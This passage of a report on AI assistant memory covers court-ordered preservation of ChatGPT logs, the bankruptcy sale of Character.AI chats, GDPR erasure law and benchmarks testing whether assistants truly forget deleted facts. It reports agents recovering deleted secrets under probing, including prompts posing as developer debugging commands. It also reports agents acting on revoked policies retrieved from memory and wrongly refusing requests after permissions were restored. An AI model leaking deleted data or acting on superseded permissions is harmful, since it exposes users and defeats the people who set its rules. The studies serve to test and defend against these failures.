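On 9 October 2025 Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI went back to deleting conversations within 30 days, but it still had to keep the data it had already set aside, which it described as a limited set from April to September 2025. The set probably reaches back to April because conversations users deleted then were still within the 30-day period when the order came. OpenAI also had to keep preserving data from accounts at internet domains the publishers had identified. Someone who deleted a conversation in June 2025 therefore could not assume it disappeared when the duty ended.

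October's order, which contains two dates, is an example of a retroactive change. Between 26 September and 9 October, a cautious company would have kept preserving data, because the judge could still have refused to approve the agreement. An assistant that later saw only the September date might wrongly conclude that the company had kept those two weeks of deleted conversations without a legal reason.

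The court dealt separately with which logs the publishers could read. The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, and the parties agreed on a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations.

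On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing information that identified users, and in December refused to reconsider. Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. Conversations that don't reproduce an article can still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, because they show what people use ChatGPT for. The judges took users' privacy seriously but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access protected it sufficiently. Stein also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose telephone calls the government secretly records.

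The whole sample predates the 2025 hold, so the conversations the publishers obtained this way were in OpenAI's ordinary logs. The hold preserved deleted conversations, but these rulings did not give the publishers access to them.

### When the holder goes bankrupt

Users of Character.AI, a platform for talking with invented characters, may soon have their chats held by a company they have never dealt with, whereas OpenAI's users had given their conversations to OpenAI itself. Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The chat histories belong to more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta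 Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

The company had told users different things about who might receive those chats. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) cites a court filing in which one of the company's chatbots, asked by users whether it would share their conversations, replied, "Not without your explicit permission". State attorneys general also say the company promised never to sell users' data, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). But a copy of the privacy policy held by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, allows the company to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets.

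American bankruptcy law has had a rule for conflicts between privacy promises and the sale of customer data since 2005, partly because of Toysmart, an online toy shop. Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' details, but tried to sell them when it failed in 2000. A subsidiary of Disney, which owned most of Toysmart, eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that the resulting rule depends on the privacy policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing. If that policy prohibits passing personal data to unrelated companies, a sale must either be consistent with the policy or go through a review. An independent consumer privacy ombudsman then advises the court, which holds a hearing before it decides.

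Character Technologies argued that its policy permitted the sale, so it needed no ombudsman. The cryptocurrency lender Celsius had made a similar argument after its 2022 bankruptcy, when it planned to sell the financial data of about 600,000 customers, according to the *Harvard Law Review* note *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*. The genetic testing company 23andMe said at the start of its 2025 bankruptcy that it would not seek an ombudsman, according to the law firm White and Williams, though the case eventually had one.

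The bankruptcy rule tests the version of Character Technologies' policy from October 2026, even for a user who confided in a chatbot in 2025 under an earlier version. This weakness matters for any assistant with a long memory. The company had updated the policy on 1 July 2026, while it was already looking for a buyer. The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, therefore asked the company for the earlier versions and an account of how it had told users about the changes.

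Lawyers dispute whether the old promises bind a buyer. The law firm Spencer Fane warns that a bankruptcy sale may not override European or Californian privacy law, and may not protect a buyer if the data was originally collected unlawfully. A senior lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge".

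Past breaches can become hard to punish after a company goes bankrupt. In July 2026 a bankruptcy court barred California from recovering money in its privacy lawsuit against the former 23andMe, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bankruptcy Court ruling on motion to enforce Chapter 11 plan*. Users' best protection may therefore be the conditions the judge puts in the order approving a sale.

The proposed contract for Character.AI would leave little room for such conditions. The states had asked for nine protections for user data, and the company's template contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 16 November the company signed a $10 million agreement with an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. This version included statements about users' consent and age checks, but those statements expire when the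 sale closes (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The contract also required a court order that allowed the chats to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and imposed no duties on the buyer that it had not accepted. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer.

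The court has made some preliminary decisions, including the auction rules, which it set on 4 November. It later ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the U.S. Trustee had chosen one by 18 November, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge also let Smirks and Pangs open the bidding on condition that the company name the firm behind it, which was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

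Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company says that user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chats, but that accounts of users under 18 will not move. As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale. It plans to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, so it is still undecided whether the earlier promises will bind the buyer.

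Leaving the minors' accounts out of the sale would not remove everything that came from them, because the sale includes models that the company trains on users' conversations. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models. Jones cites earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data, including one that used personal information from children under 13. According to the states' filings, Character Technologies told the proposed buyer that it has records of where each model's training data came from and what users had consented to. The ombudsman could use those records to check which models were trained on minors' chats.

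The company did not say in its announcement what will happen to the minors' remaining chats. Parents might reasonably want the company to erase them at once, but the chats could be evidence in the states' investigations of the company over possible privacy and consumer protection violations.

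## Erasure rights and what counts as forgetting

On 10 May the employee in item D asks the company to erase the remark about epilepsy medication. Suppose the employee works at a hospital the company runs in Ireland, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, applies. By May the remark has led to two further records. The employee's profile summary says "manages a health condition, avoid nights", and the assistant's rota notes contain its decision to leave them off night shifts. Nobody told the assistant when the month without nights was over, so it still gives the night shifts and the extra pay for them to other people.

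### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the GDPR obliges an organisation to erase someone's personal data "without undue delay" if the person asks and one of six grounds applies:

- The organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects to the use, and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue.
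- The organisation used the data unlawfully.
- European or national law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child.

The employee needs only one ground for erasure, and the simplest is that the purpose has ended. The company needed the remark to plan a month of shifts, and that month ended in March.

The right has exceptions for data that an organisation needs for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archives and research, or legal claims. Irish employers, for example, must keep records of working time for three years. The company can therefore keep the fact that the employee worked no nights in early March, but that duty doesn't justify keeping the reason. If the employee had brought a discrimination claim over the shifts, the company could keep the remark for that case.

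Under Article 12, the company has one month, until 10 June, to tell the employee what it has done. It can take two more months for complex or numerous requests, but it must tell the employee about the delay and explain it within the first month. If it refuses the request, it must give its reasons within the same month and mention the right to complain to a regulator or go to court. A request typed into a chat may well start the one-month period, so the assistant should pass it to whoever handles such requests rather than just editing its own memory.

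Article 19 also requires the company to tell outside recipients of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the assistant mentioned the medication in February when it asked a staffing agency for night cover, the company must notify the agency, and must name it if the employee asks who received the data. The company therefore needs a record of whom the assistant told, preferably one that doesn't repeat the remark.

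In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad revision of the GDPR that would leave these grounds and exceptions unchanged. That year, thirty-two authorities jointly investigated how organisations apply them and handle erasure. The resulting report, from early 2026, listed backups and the use of weak anonymisation instead of deletion among the recurring difficulties.

### Withdrawing consent

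Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. If the company had relied on the employee's consent, the March rota would remain lawful, but the assistant would have to stop using the remark once the employee withdrew consent. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that employees are free to refuse.

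Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that nobody can fully withdraw consent from a trained model. Training spreads the data's influence through the weights, so a person can consent in a moment, but undoing that requires retraining the model. Developers also keep adjusting the model, which moves it further from what the person agreed to. The text and images it produces spread online and become training data for other models, whose developers the person has never dealt with. The French regulator recommends periodic retraining where proportionate, but Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this is practical, especially for open models with no commercial business behind them.

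Training a model on personal data remains lawful if consent was valid at the time, even if the person later withdraws it. But the finished model may still contain that person's data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it is insignificant. If a model can still reproduce someone's remark, that person can still ask the developer to erase it.

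Pistilli and Trevelin are less convincing when they suggest that even complete retraining may leave residual effects. A model trained from scratch without the remark has no trace of it, unless the rest of the training data contains a copy or something derived from it. Their argument is also weaker for item D, because the assistant's memory is separate from its weights.

### Four standards of forgetting

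The word "erase" leaves open what has to be true afterwards. Four standards are possible:

| Standard | What must be true | What it means for item D |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The original record is gone | The company deletes the February message, but the summary and rota decision survive |
| Copies | Every derived copy is gone | The company also rewrites the summary and removes the rota decision |
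| Recovery | No question recovers the fact | Nobody can get the assistant to reveal the medication, even by combining other messages |
| Influence | The system behaves as if it had never known | The assistant offers the employee night shifts like anyone else |

A system can meet the recovery standard without meeting the influence standard. If the company removes every mention of health but leaves a bare "no nights" rule, no question reveals the medication, but the employee still loses the extra pay. A system can also meet only the influence standard. If a colleague separately told the assistant about the epilepsy, the assistant could behave exactly as if it had never seen the employee's remark and still answer a question about the epilepsy correctly.

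Article 17 covers personal data wherever the organisation keeps them. In *Nowak* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, so conclusions about a person count as well as facts the person supplied. The summary and the "no nights" rule are therefore the employee's data, and the company no longer needs either, so deleting only the message isn't enough. The law comes closest to the copies standard, and questioning the assistant is a useful check, because if it can still state the fact, the fact is probably stored somewhere.

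Messages that reveal the medication only when combined are harder to judge. In *OT* (2022), the court extended the stronger protection for sensitive data to data from which someone can infer sensitive information. That ruling is a good reason to stop the assistant from drawing the inference, but it hardly seems to oblige the company to delete every colleague's message about shifts in March.

The law also doesn't require everything the influence standard would. The March rota was lawful, and nobody has to redo it. But the assistant will draft the July rota after the request, and it has no reason to use the remark then.

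Suppression generally doesn't satisfy a valid request for erasure. Under the GDPR, keeping data while limiting their use is a separate measure called restriction, reserved for particular situations such as a dispute over the data's accuracy. If the company only instructed the assistant not to mention the medication, it would still hold data that it must erase.

Regulators are more flexible about how an organisation erases data. In 2018 the Austrian authority accepted that a company could erase data by permanently removing whatever linked it to the person. The British regulator, which applies the UK's version of the GDPR, lets data stay in a backup until the organisation overwrites it on schedule, if nobody uses the data in the meantime.

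### When the summary survives

The gap between the record and copies standards is easy to measure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, do so with a Forgetting Residue Score. They planted random codes in long chat histories, which the system stored as raw text, key facts or one-sentence summaries. They then deleted the codes in several ways and tried to extract them, using direct questions, indirect ones and prompts that posed as a developer's debugging command. For each layer of memory *t*, the score FRSₜ is the share of codes they could still recover from that layer. The overall score is that of the worst layer:

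FRS = maxₜ FRSₜ

When the system stored summaries of key facts and the researchers deleted only the raw text, they could still recover 21% of the codes with the model Gemma 3 12B and 22% with GPT-4o-mini. Without any deletion they recovered 21% and 20%, so deleting the raw text made no measurable difference. Most codes were unrecoverable in both cases because the summaries had never included them. Recovery fell to zero when the system made new summaries from the cleaned text, dropped the affected entries or replaced each code with a redaction mark.

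This test covered only 50 chat histories, and a random code is easy to leave out of a summary. A summary should include a remark that affects someone's shifts, so such a remark would probably survive more often.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) used summaries that copied the original text word for word. The researchers compared pairs of agents that were identical except that one received a secret code, which was later deleted, and the other received a neutral message. If only the agent that received the code can produce it, the agent did not guess it. With a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one direct question recovered the deleted code in 136 of 200 cases, and in 128 of 200 with unfamiliar names and wording. The agents that received the neutral message never produced the code.

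Searching the memory for the deleted text can miss information that a model could still reconstruct. In another test, Saleh and colleagues stored a code only as three separate parts, with a public rule for joining them. Three models still reconstructed the complete code in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the set of codes. Recovery fell to zero when the system removed every summary made from the deleted record and rebuilt them from the remaining records. That system had a complete log of which records each summary came from, which many real memory systems probably lack.

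Asking an assistant whether it has forgotten something can restore that information to its memory. In 76 cases where the Qwen model recovered a deleted code, it repeated the code in a new session 64 times. When the system also let it save the recovered code, it repeated the code all 76 times. The effect was weaker or absent in the two other models. For item D, the company should turn off memory before testing whether the remark is gone.

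A test can also miss a leak because of how it scores the replies. AfterDeleteBench recorded no leaks for two models under one set of instructions, although their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. The instructions asked for the answer in one format, and the scoring program looked for another.

### Questions after a request to forget

*GATEMEM* (2026) tests a setting much like the hospital's, in which many people share one memory. It has 91 invented episodes from four domains (medical, office, education and household), averaging 223 messages and 13 people each. The agent reads the messages in order, including some that ask it to forget a fact. At 2,218 checkpoints, someone asks it a question. The agent knows who is asking and which access rules apply, but not which of three measures the question counts towards:

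- *U*, utility, is the share of legitimate questions that it answers with all the required details.
- *A*, access violations, is the share of improper questions where it reveals protected information or fails to refuse or redact.
- *F*, forgetting failures, is the share of questions about deleted facts where it recovers, confirms or reconstructs the fact, or fails to reply that it has no such memory.

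The overall score multiplies them:

score = U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

With the full history in its prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 0.914 × 0.896 × 0.977, or about 0.80, in the medical domain. Because the score is a product, an agent that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that answers everything. But the score treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so an agent that never leaks but fails to answer a fifth of legitimate questions scores the same as one that answers them all but reveals a fifth of the deleted facts. The employee in item D would surely prefer the agent that never leaks.

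GPT-5.4 recovered or mishandled deleted facts in 2.3% of the medical checks on forgetting (4 of 177) and 11.4% of the household checks (21 of 184). Systems that searched a memory instead of reading the full history often did worse. In the education domain, the failure rate was 7.8% with the full history, 32.8% with a simple search of past messages and 37.2% with A-Mem, a dedicated memory system. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the memory method. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper and older model, failed 64.9% of the office checks even with the full history.

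The method that usually did best at "forgetting" deleted nothing. It kept both the fact and the request to forget it in the prompt, and GPT-5.4 usually complied with the request. Systems that search stored memory can retrieve the fact without the request, which may be one reason they did worse. *GATEMEM* explicitly tests what users can get out of an agent, not whether the data are physically deleted. An assistant could therefore pass nearly all these checks while the company still held the fact in breach of Article 17 of the GDPR.

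Some replies that pass the test would also fail the influence standard. When someone asked an agent to confirm a deleted instruction, the test counted it as a pass if the agent answered that the information "has been deleted and is not available". An agent that had never known the fact would not mention a deletion. If a manager asks the hospital's assistant about the employee's health, this reply reveals that there was something to delete. As with convictions, the assistant should give the same answer about everyone.

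### Facts that survive in ordinary messages

Even if the company removes the remark and every copy of it, other messages may reveal the medication. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed 456 secrets in 15 invented conversations, each lasting one to three months. Some messages state a secret outright, and about eight others reveal the same secret only when read together.

Suppose that the assistant's memory contains three such messages about item D. The employee asks whether the staff health plan covers an epilepsy drug (P), requests an afternoon off for the neurology clinic (N), and a colleague writes that the employee is off nights until some new tablets settle (C). Someone could work out the secret from P and C together, or from N and C. If R is the set of messages that state the secret outright, and each S is a smallest combination that reveals it, deleting a set of messages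 X removes the secret when

R ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S.

The company must delete every direct statement and at least one message from each revealing combination. Deleting C breaks both combinations, but deleting only P leaves the combination of N and C intact.

Zhang and colleagues measured the recovery of secrets in two ways. For native recovery, the system searched its memory as usual, and the model answered a multiple-choice question about the secret. For residual recovery, they gave the same model all the surviving material connected with the secret. After they deleted the direct statements and everything derived from them, residual recovery was still 85% to 99% across five memory designs and four models. They then had a model choose 10 more messages to delete from the 20 that a search had found, which left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable.

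Questioning the assistant revealed only some of the secrets that could still be recovered. In one system after this cleanup, the model answered correctly for 9.4% of the secrets when it relied on the system's own search, but for 43.9% when it received the surviving evidence. A user who tested the assistant would have missed almost four fifths of the secrets that the same model could still work out.

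The cleanup failed mainly because it searched for messages that resembled the request. In one case, a user asked the assistant to forget that the company had hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. The relevant messages named some of the same people and firms but used different words, and one ranked only 141st in similarity to the request. Letting the model choose its ten deletions from 60 messages instead of 20 reduced residual recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points.

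Residual recovery is a demanding test because the researchers select the relevant evidence for the model. A curious colleague couldn't do that, but an investigator with access to the memory might, and so might a later version of the assistant with better search. The researchers also designed the test secrets to have revealing messages, and nobody knows how often real secrets have them. For item D, the company could reasonably remove the reason for the absence from the colleague's message and leave the other two messages unchanged if it still needs them for the health plan and the leave records.

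Nobody can ask an assistant every possible question, so the recovery standard needs a limit before anyone can test it. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, propose one. For a deleted fact X and a question q drawn from a stated set Q, they require

Pr(q exposes X) ≤ ε.

The tester chooses ε, the questions and the parts of the system to examine before the test begins. With ε = 0.01, the system passes if at most one question in a hundred exposes the fact. A pass supports a claim only about that kind of question, so a more inventive one might still expose the fact.

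### What it costs to remove every copy

A system that keeps track of its sources can delete everything it derived from a message, but this may destroy a lot of useful memory. Lin and colleagues' LinEra system works this way. When it summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the derived memories. When it summarised four messages at a time, the same request erased 3.8%. Before the system rebuilt anything, its score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-message summaries.

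*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to avoid this loss. It counts how many sources support each entry and removes an entry only when none are left. This would be risky for item D. The employee's profile draws on many conversations, so the system would keep it, and might keep the line about a health condition too. Rebuilding the profile from the remaining messages, as Saleh and colleagues did with their summaries, removes that line and keeps the rest.

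### How long deletion takes in ChatGPT and Claude

Commercial assistants also take time to erase deleted chats. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's history at once and is removed from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, unless the company has already separated it from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons, such as a preservation order. Anthropic also deletes chats from its back end within 30 days in the consumer versions of Claude, with exceptions. Neither limit applies to saved memories, which can outlast the chat.

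| What the user does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Deletes a chat in ChatGPT | The chat goes within 30 days, but a separate saved memory stays |
| Deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise answers, but OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" in ChatGPT | What ChatGPT learned from past chats goes within 30 days, but the chats stay |
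| Deletes a chat in Claude | The chat goes within 30 days, but separately saved topics stay |

OpenAI sets no deadline for updating ChatGPT's memory summary after a user deletes a chat, and warns only that updates can take time, so it makes sense for the user to check the summary and correct it directly. Google lists chat summaries and "personalized insights" among the information it collects through its Gemini apps, so a user who wants a remark erased has to consider those as well as the chat.

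A 30-day delay would leave the hospital company little time to spare. If it started deleting the remark on 10 May, it would finish on 9 June, the day before it has to report to the employee. If it first spent a week deciding whether an exception applied, it would still be deleting the remark when the report was due.

### Removing a fact from the weights

If the company had trained a model on staff chats, it would also have to consider the model's weights. The surest method is to retrain the model without the remark, which is slow and expensive. One way to reduce the cost is to split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. Deleting the remark then requires retraining only the model whose part contained it.

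Other methods adjust a trained model's weights. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step for the unwanted text, which makes the model less likely to produce it but can damage other abilities. Wang and colleagues instead train the model to be as uncertain about the unwanted material as a randomly initialised model, while using ordinary training to protect the rest of its knowledge. They clean the external memory before the weights, because information left in either can return to the other. The model might reproduce a deleted fact and save it as a new memory, or later training might teach it a fact that survived in an old note.

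They report a 24.8% improvement in privacy on medical questions, with accuracy above 90%, but this reduces traces rather than removing them completely. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), Patil, Hase and Bansal used attacks to recover supposedly deleted facts from an edited model in 38% of attempts, although that model is now old.

Separate memory is easier to erase because specific entries can be located and deleted. *Memory as a cache* (2026) describes a design that stores what a model has read in independent blocks. Deleting a block leaves the memory identical to one that never contained it, which meets the influence standard exactly. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a long context, deleting blocks and generating a reply took about an eighth of a second, compared with 14 to 30 seconds for a standard model that had to reprocess the text.

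This guarantee covers only the memory. In tests with small models, deleting every block that contained the evidence for an answer reduced accuracy from about 0.6 to 0.36. The remaining accuracy came from the model's weights and the block it was reading at the time.

### Keeping the reason out of memory

A company has less to erase if its assistant saves less. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents in which 146 people wanted an assistant to forget something they had told it. The 15 categories they drew from these incidents include emotionally vulnerable experiences, which legal lists of sensitive data generally leave out. They then built Fence, a filter that lets the assistant use a conversation for the task at hand but keeps it out of memory if it falls into a category the user has chosen. Only fifteen people tried Fence, and all had previously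 wanted an assistant not to retain something. They described it as more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards.

Such a filter would have worked badly for item D if the employee had chosen to exclude health. The assistant would have handled the request in February but forgotten the restriction by the next conversation, and might have scheduled a night shift while the medication was still new. Saving "no nights until 15 March", without the reason, and deleting the entry on that date would have worked better. In May, the company would then have had only the original chat to erase, and the employee would have been back on night shifts since March.

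## Knowing which rule is in force now

An entry that reads "no nights until 15 March" helps only if the assistant can tell on 16 March that the date has passed. Following a timed duty takes four steps. The assistant has to know the time, notice the trigger, work out which rule is now in force, and apply that rule to every record it reads. Each step can fail in its own way:

| Step | How it could fail |
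|---|---|
| Know the time | The assistant takes the year to be 2025, so it treats the release of the results on 3 March 2027 as still to come |
| Notice the trigger | The court seals the conviction on 1 June, but the assistant never checks the court's notices |
| Work out the rule | The lawyers lift the hold on the complaint file, but the assistant loses track of this in a long log and keeps the file |
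| Apply the rule to each record | The assistant has stored the sealing order, but a search returns the note from January and it answers from that |

A failure at any one of the four steps is enough to breach the duty. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only about 81% of the time. Researchers have mostly tested the steps separately, and on tasks other than keeping secrets.

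### Knowing the time

A language model has no clock, so it relies on the date the application puts in the prompt or, if there is none, on an estimate of the date from its training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures that estimate with two tasks. One is to ask the model for the current year. The other is to give it an opening such as "In 2019 there" and compare the probability of a past-tense verb ("was") with that of a present or future one ("is", "will"). The model's implied current year is the first year for which the past tense is less likely.

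In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year close to the end of the training data. An assistant that assumed such a year by default would wrongly withhold the results in April 2027, because it would think the embargo was still running, and wrongly disclose the conviction that June, because it would think the sealing order had not yet taken effect.

Stating the year in the system prompt (the standing instructions an application places before a conversation) corrects only part of this. A small model trained with such prompts gave the right year for 94.6% of 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, but its verb tenses matched the target for only 1.7%. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model, always gave the right year and matched the tense for 53.3%. Most of those years are far from any date an assistant will face, and the experiment didn't test whether the mismatch leads to wrong disclosures.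 A milder error seems more likely, such as a draft saying that the company "will report" results it published last week.

Item A depends on an hour rather than a year. Ordinary code can compare the server's clock with the release time and give the model the result, so the model doesn't have to compare dates itself. The application should do this for every request, because an employee may open a chat on the evening of 2 March and continue it the next morning, when the date at the top of the prompt is wrong.

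### Noticing the trigger

In psychology, prospective memory means remembering to do something at a later time or when a particular event occurs. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test of it for AI agents. Each agent works through a simulated week of 80 steps. At every step, it has to continue some everyday activity and decide whether any pending task is due. Some tasks depend on the time, such as taking medication at 21:00, and others depend on an event, such as a slot opening in a booking portal. The agent sees the clock, email and other sources of information only when it checks them.

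If TP is the number of tasks the agent does when they are due, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of due tasks it misses, its score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight set-ups. The best set-up, in which the agent could switch on periodic reminders for itself, averaged 65.1%. The highest score for any one model was GPT-5.4's 79.1%. In the best set-up, agents completed 54.7% of the tasks that required checking the clock, but only 10.0% of those that required checking another hidden source. No set-up did better than 50% on tasks that carried over to a later day, or on tasks that somebody had changed, rescheduled or cancelled. Only seven tasks in the week carried over, so the figure for those is rough.

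The hospital's items resemble the harder tasks. Item A's release is weeks away and the board may postpone it, while item B changes because of a court order that appears in the court's records but not in any conversation.

More frequent reminders have mixed effects. When the system forced a reminder every 30 simulated minutes, agents completed more of the tasks that depended on hidden information, but false alarms rose from 178 to 489 and the average score fell to 57.8%. A false alarm about medication is a nuisance, but one about item C could lead the assistant to erase a file that a patient needs.

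*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) adds that an agent may not know the right action when it forms an intention, because the action can depend on what it learns later. The complaint file review planned for 21 December is an example, since a hold may be in force by then.

A longer memory can make matters worse. *Always-On Agents*, a survey by Ding and colleagues, describes TriggerBench, a test in which agents had to act on a stored constraint without being prompted. Their performance fell sharply as the context grew. When a duty has a known date or a known source of orders, it makes more sense to have a scheduler or a court notification service alert the assistant than to rely on the model to check.

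### Working out the rule from a history

Even if an assistant receives every order and notice and saves them all in a log, it must still work out which rule is now in force. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, tested this with logs of who may write to which computer resource. The events include grants, withdrawals, reinstatements, expiry dates and changes of group membership, and the model must determine whether a given service may act now. The histories come in pairs that differ only in the order of the deciding events or in one detail of them, and the two histories in each pair have opposite correct answers.

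The events also come from sources of different rank. Let the decision in force have rank ℓ and expire at time u. A new decision of rank ℓ′ at time t replaces it only if

ℓ′ ≥ r, where r = ℓ if u ≥ t, and r = 0 otherwise.

An expired decision therefore no longer blocks other decisions. Suppose the hospital ranks courts 3, the legal department 2 and recruitment 1. On 1 June, the court bars recruiters from seeing the conviction, with no expiry date. On 8 June, a recruitment manager writes that recruiters may use all the January files again. Recruiters still may not see the conviction, because the court's decision has not expired and the court outranks recruitment. An assistant that followed the latest message would let them see it.

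Open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered 72% to 86% of questions correctly after 8 or 16 events, but only 48% to 55% after 256, about the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, reached 95% at 256 events and fell to 87% at 1,024. When it received a table of the current state instead of the 1,024 events, it reached 99% and read about a twentieth as much text. Today's strongest models could probably handle longer logs, but they would need more compute as the log grows.

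Combining the events is harder for the models than interpreting each one. Qwen2.5-14B correctly interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 log lines given one at a time. When Guo and Guo gave two models the interpreted events and had them update a table, accuracy after 256 events was 59% and 58%. When ordinary code updated the table by a fixed rule instead, the same models answered 80% and 84% of questions correctly from it.

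Asking a model to keep its own summary of the current rules worked badly too. Qwen2.5-14B rewrote its summary every 16 events, and by the end only 8 of 80 summaries still mentioned the relevant permission, although there was space left. The model had dropped entries it classified as inactive and never restored them.

Models tended to retain prohibitions but miss reinstatements. After 64 events, Qwen2.5-14B wrongly refused 11 of 19 requests where someone had withdrawn a permission and later restored it. A hospital assistant with the same tendency would withhold item A even after its release. Most of the loss came from the length of the log and from events about other permissions, while extra changes to the permission in question made little difference. So even if the conviction changes status only once, the assistant could lose track of it among a thousand notices about other people.

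The company could therefore keep a table with one row per duty. The model would read each notice and extract the change, and code would update the row. The model would then not have to reconstruct the current rule from the whole log.

### When the store returns a revoked record

A correct table doesn't help if the assistant answers from an old record without checking the table. Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it, which preserves the history for audits. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether the mark has any effect when an agent later searches the memory. The missing check, which they call retrieval-time validity, is whether a record is still current when the agent reads it. For a timed duty, use of the record must also still be permitted at that moment.

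The paper examined five systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. Each of nine scenarios pairs a revoked policy that permits a harmful action with a current one that forbids it. In one, the old policy lets a single reviewer approve a software release, and in another it lets staff send personal data to outside vendors. Eight scenarios use policies like these, and the ninth uses a stored instruction to grant access.

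The researchers loaded the two records by direct or indirect insertion. In direct insertion, they wrote both records in the system's own format, with the old one already revoked where the system allowed it. In indirect insertion, they described the change in ordinary prose and left the system to detect the revocation. They then asked a routine question, and the system returned the records most similar to the question, usually up to ten. An agent read the text of those records, without their dates or status, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Nine models made this choice ten times per scenario.

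Under direct insertion, two set-ups returned the revoked policy and ranked it first in every scenario. They were Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its normal filter for expired records switched off, so the mem0 result doesn't represent mem0 as shipped. Agents took the unsafe action in 358 of 810 trials with Graphiti and 341 of 810 with mem0, or 43.1% overall. The old policies probably ranked first because their wording tended to be more absolute, which similarity search favours.

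More capable models were not reliably safer. The rate ran from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3%. The two texts gave the agents no indication of which policy was current. The rate was 12.9% in the five scenarios with an explicit rule against the action and 81.0% in the four without one. The rule seemed to help, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

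Shen and colleagues then compared several defences on the same trials:

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| A check that blocks actions in conflict with current policy | 18.1% |
| A filter that removes revoked records before the agent reads anything | 0% |

The instruction had little effect because nothing in the prompt identified the superseded fact. The check on actions worked better, but it had an unrealistic advantage because it received the text of the revoked policies.

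The filter's perfect result depends on a correct mark that the filter can read. Across both ways of loading the records, the systems failed in three forms:

- **The system never records the revocation.** Under indirect insertion, cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both policies and marked neither in all nine scenarios.
- **The system records the revocation but hides it.** Zep marked the old policy in six of nine scenarios, but didn't pass the mark on to the application, which therefore had nothing to filter by.
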